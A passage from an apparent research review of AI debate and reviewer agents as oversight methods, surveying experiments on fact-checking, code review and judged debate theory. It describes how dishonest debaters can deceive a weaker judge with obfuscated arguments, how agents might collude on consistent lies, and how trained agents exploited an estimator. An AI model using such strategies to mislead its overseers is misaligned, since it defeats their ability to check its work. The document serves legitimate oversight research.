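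These gains were statistically significant, but the control doesn't separate the effect of debate from that of extra computation, because DebateCV generates several arguments for each claim whereas HerO generates one answer. He and colleagues did test a vote among three agents, but those agents had no training. A vote among several HerO answers would have been a better control. They do rule out the possibility that the moderator merely benefited from a larger model's arguments, since accuracy was still 72.6% when the debaters also ran on Llama-3.1-8B.

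A strong single agent can judge claims more accurately than an elaborate debate. In *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*, Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) tested a system called PROClaim on 120 claims about COVID-19. PROClaim has two opposing counsel, expert witnesses, a critic and three judges. The agents search for more evidence as they argue, then swap sides and repeat the trial. PROClaim judged 98 claims correctly, an ordinary debate judged 86, and a single call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved evidence judged 103. GPT-5-mini was also one of the two counsel in PROClaim, so the full system did worse than one of its own models used alone.

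The difference of five claims could easily be chance, and PROClaim used about 211,000 tokens per claim. Its accuracy also varied widely across three runs, which scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the trial leaves a record of the reasoning that a single call lacks. The record may matter to an auditor, but it isn't evidence of fewer errors. The scoring rule also counts a claim as supported unless the judges refute it. This is reasonable when every claim is either true or false, but elsewhere it would give credit for indecision.

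Chowdhury and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The system judged 9 fewer claims correctly without new searches during the debate, 5 fewer without the change of sides, 4 fewer with one judge instead of three, and 1 fewer without the agents' reviews of their own performance. Only the first drop is large enough to be more than weak evidence, and that version also allowed fewer rounds. Without new searches, the judges agreed with one another more often but were also wrong more often.

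*Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) presents CARP, which puts different language models into a team that supports a claim and a team that tries to refute it. The paper reports significant gains over single agents and over teams built on one model, especially for claims that require several pieces of evidence. But CARP also splits claims into parts, plans the verification and retrieves evidence in several steps, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of debate. Removing parts of the system showed that both the opposing teams and the stepwise retrieval contributed. This supports using them together, but it doesn't show that opposing teams would beat the same models voting on the same evidence with an equal budget.

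### More evidence or more agents

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), retrieving evidence reduced failures more than changing the number or arrangement of agents. The researchers changed one feature of a debate at a time and compared results on the same questions. On two sets of questions that require combining facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% (95% interval for the reduction, 32.7 to 43.8 points). Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy stopped groups from switching back and forth between answers, but they failed about as often as without one.

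These comparisons isolate the effect of evidence, not the effect of checking. An agent that retrieves the right passage may never make the error that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch.

Pitre and colleagues also counted how often discussion made the group's answer better or worse than the majority answer in the first round. The net change is the difference between the two columns.

| Questions | Wrong majority corrected (%) | Right majority spoiled (%) | Net change (points) |
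|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, combining facts | 24.9 | 4.8 | +20.1 |
| MuSiQue, combining facts | 16.3 | 1.8 | +14.5 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 13.2 | 1.4 | +11.8 |
| FinQA, financial reports | 12.8 | 2.0 | +10.8 |
| Ethics, moral judgements | 3.3 | 12.3 | −9.0 |

Most wrong majorities stayed wrong, as Pitre and colleagues stress, but discussion corrected more answers than it spoiled in every set except the moral judgements, where agents have no source data to settle a disagreement. A sixth set, of medical questions, showed a gain of 56 points, but the first majority was right only 7% of the time, so the agents may have started without something they needed.

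None of these gains was measured against a matched control. The later rounds gave the agents more attempts, and some configurations gave them tools. A vote over the same number of fresh answers might have corrected many of the same mistakes.

The same study compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%. Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. That gap is partly a matter of definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. But the equal rates of faulty reasoning suggest that builders should look at how a system handles mistakes as well as how often it makes them.

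### Proxies for fewer errors

Some studies measure something easier than correctness. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) tested VerifyAgent, which checks research hypotheses against published abstracts. An advocate looks for support, a skeptic looks for problems, and an arbitrator updates each claim's status. All three run on the same model, DeepSeek-R1-32B. The tests covered 40 hypotheses and had no answer key, so they can't show whether the final verdicts were right.

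Eze's closest substitute is a hallucination rate, the share of supported claims whose quoted evidence was too far from the claim in meaning, according to a small language model. The rate was 21.7% for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for a single critic, which was not a significant difference. Given the spread in the results, the gap would have had to be about 16 points to be significant. Eze warns that the measure only tests whether the quotation is on the right topic. A second program rated the quotations as supporting the claims equally well in both systems.

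VerifyAgent produced more varied arguments than a debate with identical prompts and marked more claims as contested (22.0% against 15.4%). But the single critic marked 20.1%, so most of that increase did not require a debate. VerifyAgent also made about eight calls to the model, while the single critic made one pass, so even a significant difference between them would not have shown whether the checking or the extra computation was responsible.

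VerifyAgent also stops when its conclusions stop changing, which cut the number of calls by a factor of 2.4 compared with a fixed three rounds. In the experiment, though, every clarifying question the system asked received the same reply, that no more context was available. In 36 of 40 runs, nothing changed after the first round, so the system stopped. This shows that the rule can detect a lack of new information, but not that it stops at the right time when new information is arriving.

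Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, asked whether the probabilities a language model assigns to each piece of text it writes reveal bad reasoning. Low probabilities suggest uncertainty. In their debates about essay scores, one GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a score and an auditor looked for flaws. GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning of both and flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence.

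The probabilities separated the first agent's failures from its sound responses with a score of 0.804, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the auditor the score was only 0.634, which is a reason to be wary of using a reviewer's confidence to decide which of its objections to trust. Both scores are optimistic because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest. The grades also came from a model's judgement rather than a comparison with known scores. The experiment didn't include debates without an auditor, so it gives no evidence about whether auditing reduces errors.

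### Code review

Software offers a better test because the source data is a repository that a reviewer can read and run. In an early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to comment on problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid contractors did. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

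A reviewer that can run the code can discard some of these false reports. If it claims that a function fails on an empty list, it can call the function with one. A builder can require a failing test with every reported bug and drop reports without one. This rule also removes some real problems, such as a security weakness that is hard to trigger. The reviewer may also write a test that expects the wrong behaviour, so a person or a second check should confirm what the code is supposed to do.

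A passing test suite is weaker evidence than a failing test because it shows only that the code handles the cases someone thought to include. Pitre and colleagues found that when agents overlooked an unusual case, they were about 1.5 times as likely to fail later at redoing a calculation as agents in comparable debates. They recommend testing specifically for such cases in programming tasks.

Teams that use a reviewer every day can easily measure how often developers change their code in response to its comments. This rate is useful, but it mainly measures whether the comments are worth reading. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain a bug. It comments on 80 changes, and developers act on 60 of the comments. Of those 60, only 40 concern a real bug, and the other 20 concern style. Developers accepted 75% of the comments, but the reviewer missed 60 of the 100 bugs.

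To estimate how many bugs the reviewer misses, a team can have it review copies of real changes with bugs planted in them, or the original versions of past changes that later caused failures. Planted bugs are easy to count but may be simpler than real ones. Past failures are realistic, but the model may have seen the later fix during training, so the team should use private code or recent changes.

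Code review needs the same control as any other task. An author agent that can run the tests may fix most of its own mistakes if given the reviewer's token budget. The team should compare this setup with one that uses a separate reviewer, and record how many bugs reach the main code, how many correct changes the reviewer delays or damages, and how much time people spend reading its comments.

### Conditions for success and failure

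The size of each effect depends on the control, and few controls matched the reviewer condition in both tools and tokens. The differences between conditions are still a useful guide for builders to where a reviewer is likely to help.

| Effect on errors | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Agents can retrieve evidence they would otherwise lack | Pitre and colleagues: failures fell from 74.6% to 36.4% |
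| Fewer | Agents search again during the debate | Chowdhury and colleagues: 9 more claims right out of 120 |
| Fewer missed, but more false alarms | Two different models of similar ability debate their disagreements and quote the text | Chen and colleagues: gains of 2.1 and 2.6 points in F2 over a single answer from the better model, and in a separate test a lead over repeated answers and a vote with about the same number of tokens |
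| Fewer | A moderator has trained on corrected debates | He and colleagues: gains of 2.6 and 5.8 points with retrieved evidence, without a matched budget |
| No clear change | The team has more agents or assigned roles but the same evidence | Pitre and colleagues: no significant reduction |
| No clear change | One model plays every role and reads the same abstracts | Eze: 21.7% against 25.9% on a proxy for errors |
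| No clear change | A single agent already gets about 90% right | Chen and colleagues: no gain on school mathematics |
| More | Debaters must defend assigned answers and the judge has no special training | Chen and colleagues: almost 19 points lower in F2; He and colleagues: less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons |
| More | Agents discuss moral judgements that no source data can settle | Pitre and colleagues: 9 points below the first majority |

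## How judged debate is meant to work, and where the check on facts enters

In the experiments on fact-checking and error detection, debaters who had to defend assigned answers usually made an untrained judge less accurate. In the original proposal for judged debate, which Irving and colleagues described in 2018, each agent instead chooses its own answer, and both may give the same one.

### The game and its incentive

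Both agents see the question and state their answers before arguing. After a limited number of statements, the judge picks the winner. One agent wins exactly what the other loses (a zero-sum game), so neither gains by covering for the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but warned that the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies.

Developers would use these debates to train agents. After training, an agent can answer a question without a debate, and developers hope it has learned to give answers that would survive an opponent's criticism.

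The proposal's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to make every later statement fit both the lie and the facts the judge can see, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy, and training agents to win should also make them honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test by experiment, and allow that it may hold in some settings and not others.

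"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Nobody lists every relevant fact, such as the beaches or the season. The judge relies on each agent to have picked its strongest point, and so can decide from one line of argument without hearing the others. Debate can also catch omissions, which a reviewer that checks claim by claim often misses. Neither opening answer mentioned the passport, but Alice had a reason to raise it because it counted against Bob's answer.

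### Narrowing a dispute to one lookup

The monthly sales figures in the reviewer example add up to 1,300 thousand units. Suppose Alice claims the total was 1,330, and the judge has time to look up only one month. The judge can still settle the dispute if Alice has to split each disputed total into two parts and Bob chooses which part to challenge, until only one month is in dispute.

| Total in dispute | Alice's split | Part Bob challenges |
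|---|---|---|
| Whole year: 1,330 | January to June 665, July to December 665 | July to December |
| July to December: 665 | July to September 328, October to December 337 | July to September |
| July to September: 328 | July 126, August and September 202 | July |

The judge looks up July, finds 96, and Bob wins. Alice's parts have to add up to the total she claimed, so at least one part is wrong at every split, even if she hides the extra 30 in a different month or spreads it over several. If she had told the truth throughout, the lookup would have confirmed her figure whichever month Bob chose. Even for a total over a million rows, about 20 splits are enough to narrow the dispute to a single row.

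Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below some very large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for half of it, and Bob picks the half where she is wrong. They repeat this until the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

The lookup at the end is the only point where the debate is checked against the source data. Without it, Alice would insist on 126 and Bob on 96, and the judge would have no good reason to believe either. Irving and colleagues let agents reveal small parts of a source that is too large for the judge to read, but require that those parts be impossible to fake.

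### The PSPACE result

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

Irving and colleagues showed that a debate can settle any question in PSPACE if both agents play optimally, even when the judge can do only a modest amount of work. Their judge is a program H whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. With one agent proposing evidence x, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. An opponent who replies with y adds another layer, because Alice now wins only if she has an x that survives every possible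 y. With more turns, the condition for a yes becomes

there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, …) accepts.

Every question in PSPACE has this form, and the number of turns grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The judge's work stays modest because the debaters do all the searching.

The result assumes agents with unlimited computing power and a judge that applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and list ways real debates could fall short. Human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They may lose track of a debate of a hundred statements even if they can follow any three in a row. Training could also go in circles, with both agents becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then losing to an agent that starts lying again. Some of these problems are measurable. For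 instance, if the judge's opinion still swings with every statement near the end, the debate hasn't settled the question.

### The MNIST experiment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They had no agents that could reason better than a human judge, so they used agents that knew more than the judge. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. Many later experiments also hide information from the judge.

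The researchers first trained the judge to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen strokes. In the debate, one agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each. A debater could not alter a pixel but could choose a misleading one. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate in which the liar may change its claim | Debate in which the liar must name its digit first |
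|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages are the share of images that the judge got right. Naming the digit in advance made a large difference because the honest agent could then choose pixels that separate, say, a 5 from an 8, instead of having to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same few pixels. The test was still demanding, since the researchers ran a separate debate for each wrong digit and counted the image as a loss if any of the nine lies succeeded.

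In most successful lies, the dishonest debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke. To show that a 5 is not an 8, an honest debater would need to point to an empty spot where an 8 has a line, and the rules didn't allow that.

The experiment shows that true evidence chosen by opposing sides can give a judge much more information than the same amount of random evidence. It reveals less about training, because neither agent learned to be honest or to lie. The researchers decided which agent would be honest, and both agents found their moves by a search that could consult the judge at every step.

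Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters describe a photograph of a cat or a dog and each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits she is right. The possibility of a check can therefore keep debaters honest about many facts that nobody checks. The honest player usually won in informal games, but the 2018 paper reports no formal test.

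### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could win the sales debate because he knew every month's figure, but an honest debater may not know where the opponent's argument goes wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many of them about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, but in which neither could find the false step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

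A simple example of how a dishonest debater can win uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but can't tell which, because a reliable way to choose would also be a way to factor the number. The same problem recurs at every further split. In the end, the judge checks one small range, almost certainly finds no factor there, and sides with the dishonest debater.

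Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then supports that claim in the same way.

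Checking steps at random rarely exposes a single flaw in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. This can also hurt an honest debater, since a liar can claim that a long, correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge can hardly tell the two cases apart, because every inspected step looks fine in both. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when it contains many flaws.

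### Doubly-efficient debate

One way round the problem is to make the whole argument explicit before anyone objects. In the main protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each step is simple enough to check by itself, so an honest Bob can go through them all and find the error. The honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to solve the problem being debated, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because both the debaters and the judge can work within realistic limits.

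The protocol depends on a trusted source, known in the theory as an oracle. The oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step, and it can represent human judgement, a search result or a sensor reading. During training, the debaters predict the oracle's answers, and only the judge consults it. The judge does so the same number of times however long the argument is.

The judge also needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that for a calculation of s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob disputes, and 3 for the result Alice claimed for that step and its two inputs. The count excludes the work of the debaters, who still have to write out or examine the million steps.

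Claims are harder to check when the source gives varying answers, as human raters do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods and predicts that 75% of raters would agree with her. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

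Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument, so the guarantee holds only if the conclusion is not too sensitive to them. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number, K. If the probability of each answer from the source changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final conclusion must change by less than K times that amount. The number of questions for the judge then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

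The constant can be large. For K = 1, the protocol as printed has the judge take about 20 million samples at the disputed step, because the proof uses very conservative constants. A practical version would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

Writing out the argument is the larger burden. Someone has to be able to set out the full reasoning in steps that a person could check. For a large change to a program, that would mean explaining every part of the code in advance.

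### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims but no longer required the critic to locate the error. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on that part until they reach a claim that human judgement can settle.

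Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each part a probability of 90%. Nine of the parts are true, so Alice will probably pick a true one, where his error is only 10 points. If she splits that part in the same way and picks again, his next error will be about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of the errors she points out, so she gets almost no reward for hiding the flaw.

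The same rule lets Bob cast doubt on a correct argument. If all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs all of them, he can again give each a 90% chance of being true and claim that at least one is probably false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The argument that needs all ten parts has a ρ of 10.

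Their example of a sturdier argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies do. At least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so Bob would have to give each favourable study a 25% chance of error to make the conclusion certain to fail. Here ρ is 4, although the argument has 60 parts.

The theorem also requires that Alice can answer every part correctly when asked. With d rounds of splitting, it then gives two guarantees:

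- An honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, using only moderately more computation than she does.

Together these mean Alice earns more by being right more often. But with ρ = 4 and three rounds, the difference in reward between always being right and always being wrong is only 1/256 of the largest reward available in the final check. Developers might need a great many debates to train on such a small difference. The bound on Bob's computation also grows more than eightfold with each extra part in a split, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time.

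The protocol errs towards rejection, so Alice loses on average if she can find only unstable arguments for a true answer. The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so giving a false answer is no safer when the argument for it is unstable. Both guarantees concern incentives over many questions, and the judge may still be wrong on any one of them. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

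The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training will find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models as the trusted source. They report that the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that revealed nothing. Both agents started from a model with only about a billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The researchers also trained the estimator on the correct label for each part, whereas in the theory the judge checks only the last part. The result is a reason for caution about training and doesn't contradict the theorem, but a safety case based on debate would need evidence on both.

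### How a reviewer differs from a critic

A reviewer agent and a critic both look for errors in another agent's work, but they work under different rules.

| Question | Reviewer agent | Critic in a judged debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the claim to check? | The reviewer, within its limit on tool calls | Usually the critic, but the prover in prover-estimator debate |
| Who has a reason to find the error? | The reviewer has instructions to look, but usually gains nothing by succeeding | The critic, who wins by exposing it |
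| Who decides? | The reviewer labels the claim, then a vote or a synthesizer settles the answer | The judge |
| What if no data settles the claim? | It stays unverified | The judge weighs the arguments, or accepts that the question is open |
| What is guaranteed? | Nothing beyond the error rates a builder has measured | Honesty pays, if the assumptions about the debaters and judge hold |

The incentive to win affects which claims get checked. A reviewer can fill its report with easy confirmations without penalty, as TS-Debate's reviewers may have done, but a critic who did this would lose every debate against a liar. A critic can also lose by raising a false alarm, as in doubly-efficient debate, where Bob loses if the step he disputes is correct. Most reviewers have no such incentive to find false claims or avoid false alarms.

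A reviewer that looks up the data and then issues a verdict acts as both critic and judge, and the author has no chance to reply. In a debate, the author of the sales report could reply that "lasting harm" referred to growth, and the judge would have to decide which reading mattered.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how this could work for a code change. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author defends the function by tracing the calculation. The critic then disputes one step, which calls a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number, which a reviewer agent could also do once the debate had identified it as the fact that matters.

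Debate works less well when no source can settle a claim. A reviewer can mark the claim that a price rise caused July's fall as unverified, but a judge who has to pick a winner may favor the better arguer on a question nobody can answer. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges reward an agent for admitting ignorance, but only if it can show why the question can't be settled. Otherwise an agent could win every debate by pleading ignorance.

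The guarantees also depend on how evenly matched the two sides are. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that both conditions may be unrealistic. Irving and colleagues would get equal ability by using the same model on both sides. But then both sides may share a false belief, as a reviewer and an author may when they run on the same model.

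Chen, Kalai and Xi study proofs with one prover and no opponent, which is closer to a reviewer's usual position. In one version, the judge makes random checks against a source such as a database. This works if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would hold even if a small share of the source's answers were wrong. Suppose a report says that 7,000 of 10,000 survey replies were favourable and concludes that most customers are satisfied. For that conclusion to be false, the author must have misread at least 2,000 replies, and 14 random lookups would have a better than 95% chance of finding one. The claim that no reply mentions a safety fault is not robust, because a single misread reply could make it false, and 14 lookups would almost certainly miss that reply. The formal method also requires the prover to show that it used the source's answers correctly. A reviewer can sometimes rerun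 the calculation instead.

Review by an agent is a special case of judged debate under three conditions. The author must commit to its claims before the reviewer chooses what to check, the reviewer must tie each objection to a particular value or step, and something other than the reviewer must check that value or step. A short program can do this check when the claim is about a number. The review then amounts to a doubly-efficient debate with a single objection.

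Most reviewer systems don't go that far. TS-Debate, for example, has no weaker judge and doesn't train its reviewers against an author trying to deceive them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a trained pair of debaters could eventually work without a human judge. One debater, Alice, would give an answer, which would stand unless the other, Bob, pointed out a flaw. To a user, this would look much like an ordinary author and reviewer. But Bob's silence would be better evidence that the answer is sound, because he would have learned to find flaws by winning debates decided by human judgement.

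## Experiments with judges who can check claims

In theory, a judged debate ends in one small fact that the judge can check. Experimenters have tried several versions of that check, including a program that compares quotations with a text and a fixed number of factual questions the judge may ask. The results depend heavily on how much the judge could see or work out before the debate.

### Stories the judge cannot read

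Early experimenters imitated the gap between a strong system and a weak overseer by hiding the source from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people in every role. Two debaters read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long, then one argued for the right answer to a hard question about it and the other for a wrong answer. The judge saw the question and both answers but not the story. General knowledge was little help because the story was fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

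A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were exact. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancy sessions, in which the expert's assigned answer was wrong half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancy sessions began only in June 2023, four months into the data collection. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

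*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found a clear gain from AI debaters on questions from the same reading test. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, with the same total word limit as a consultant. The table gives the percentage of questions the judge got right.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the whole story |
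|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more |

The last figure for people comes from the makers of the reading test, and Khan and colleagues expected it to be too low for the questions they selected.

They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters led the judge to the right answer more often, because the side with the true answer gained more from the added skill than the side with the false one. More persuasive consultants led the judge to the right answer less often. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to win debates against copies of itself, which also made judges more accurate.

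### What a verified quotation proves

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a program compares each quotation with the story and labels it verified if the words match a passage exactly, and unverified if they don't. The researchers instruct the judge to trust only verified quotations.

Without this program, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a scene to support it, and a judge who hadn't read the story could not tell. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates in which the debaters can offer verified evidence. They expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

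As in ColMAD, a genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim, because it is irrelevant or because the next paragraph reverses its meaning. In a debate, the opponent can point this out by quoting the next paragraph. Consultancy uses the same program but has no opponent. In the human sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, 52% of consultancy errors came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. The most common cause of errors in debates, accounting for 46%, was an honest debater who missed an important argument or quotation. Khan and colleagues found the same weakness in honest AI debaters, which often chose their quotations badly.

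The quotation-checking program stops debaters from inventing evidence, and the opponent makes it harder for them to leave evidence out. Some reviewer systems copy only the quotation check, so they lack the opponent's protection against omitted evidence.

### When the judge can see the source

In these experiments, debate considerably helped judges who hadn't read the story, but judges who read it did better still. For the language model judge, debate closed about 28 points of the 44-point gap between guessing and reading the story. This suggests that much of the gain came from giving the judge parts of a text it lacked, so the gain should shrink once the judge has the text.

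Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Compared with judges answering alone, debate improved accuracy on reading questions where the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

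A random consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge hears only that argument. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating this baseline shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to argue for, and the wrong answer still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

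### A critic for code, puzzles and mathematics

When the judge can see the whole problem, a critic can help only by pointing out something the judge overlooked or couldn't work out. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. In their proposer-critic protocol, the critic was as strong as the proposer, which wrote the answer, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. No model had to defend an answer it thought was false.

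In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three sets of hard mathematics problems. The table combines all eight tests and gives macro-F1 scores out of 100, which average the judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers. If 60% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Answer with its author's defence (consultancy) | Answer with one critique | Full debate |
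|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
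| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the five pairings on code and puzzles, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three and made no measurable difference in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, one of the three gains, for Qwen3.5-122B on code, fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 as the consultancy score rose.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected right answers about as often. This matters if developers train models on the verdicts, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

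Elasky and colleagues also tested whether the critic helped only by adding computation. On code, they replaced it with a second consultant who wrote and defended another answer. The score rose 2.1 points with the stronger Qwen pairing, which could be chance, and fell 5.6 points with the weaker one. They didn't run this control on the puzzles.

In mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points on one pairing and 6.4 on another, and Elasky and colleagues count both as successes. But in the second pairing, the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, 68.2 after reading the author's defence of it, and 74.6 after a full debate. The defence had persuaded the judge to approve wrong answers, and the critic only reversed that effect. Compared with a judge who sees only the answer, debate is clearly ahead in four of the eight tests instead of five.

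Rebuttals made almost no difference. On the pairings where debate helped on code and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A builder who wants a single verdict on each answer can therefore stop after one critique, which is close to what an ordinary reviewer agent produces. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

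### Checking a critique and trusting it

Elasky and colleagues argue that success requires a critic who is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and a judge who treats the critique as a claim to check.

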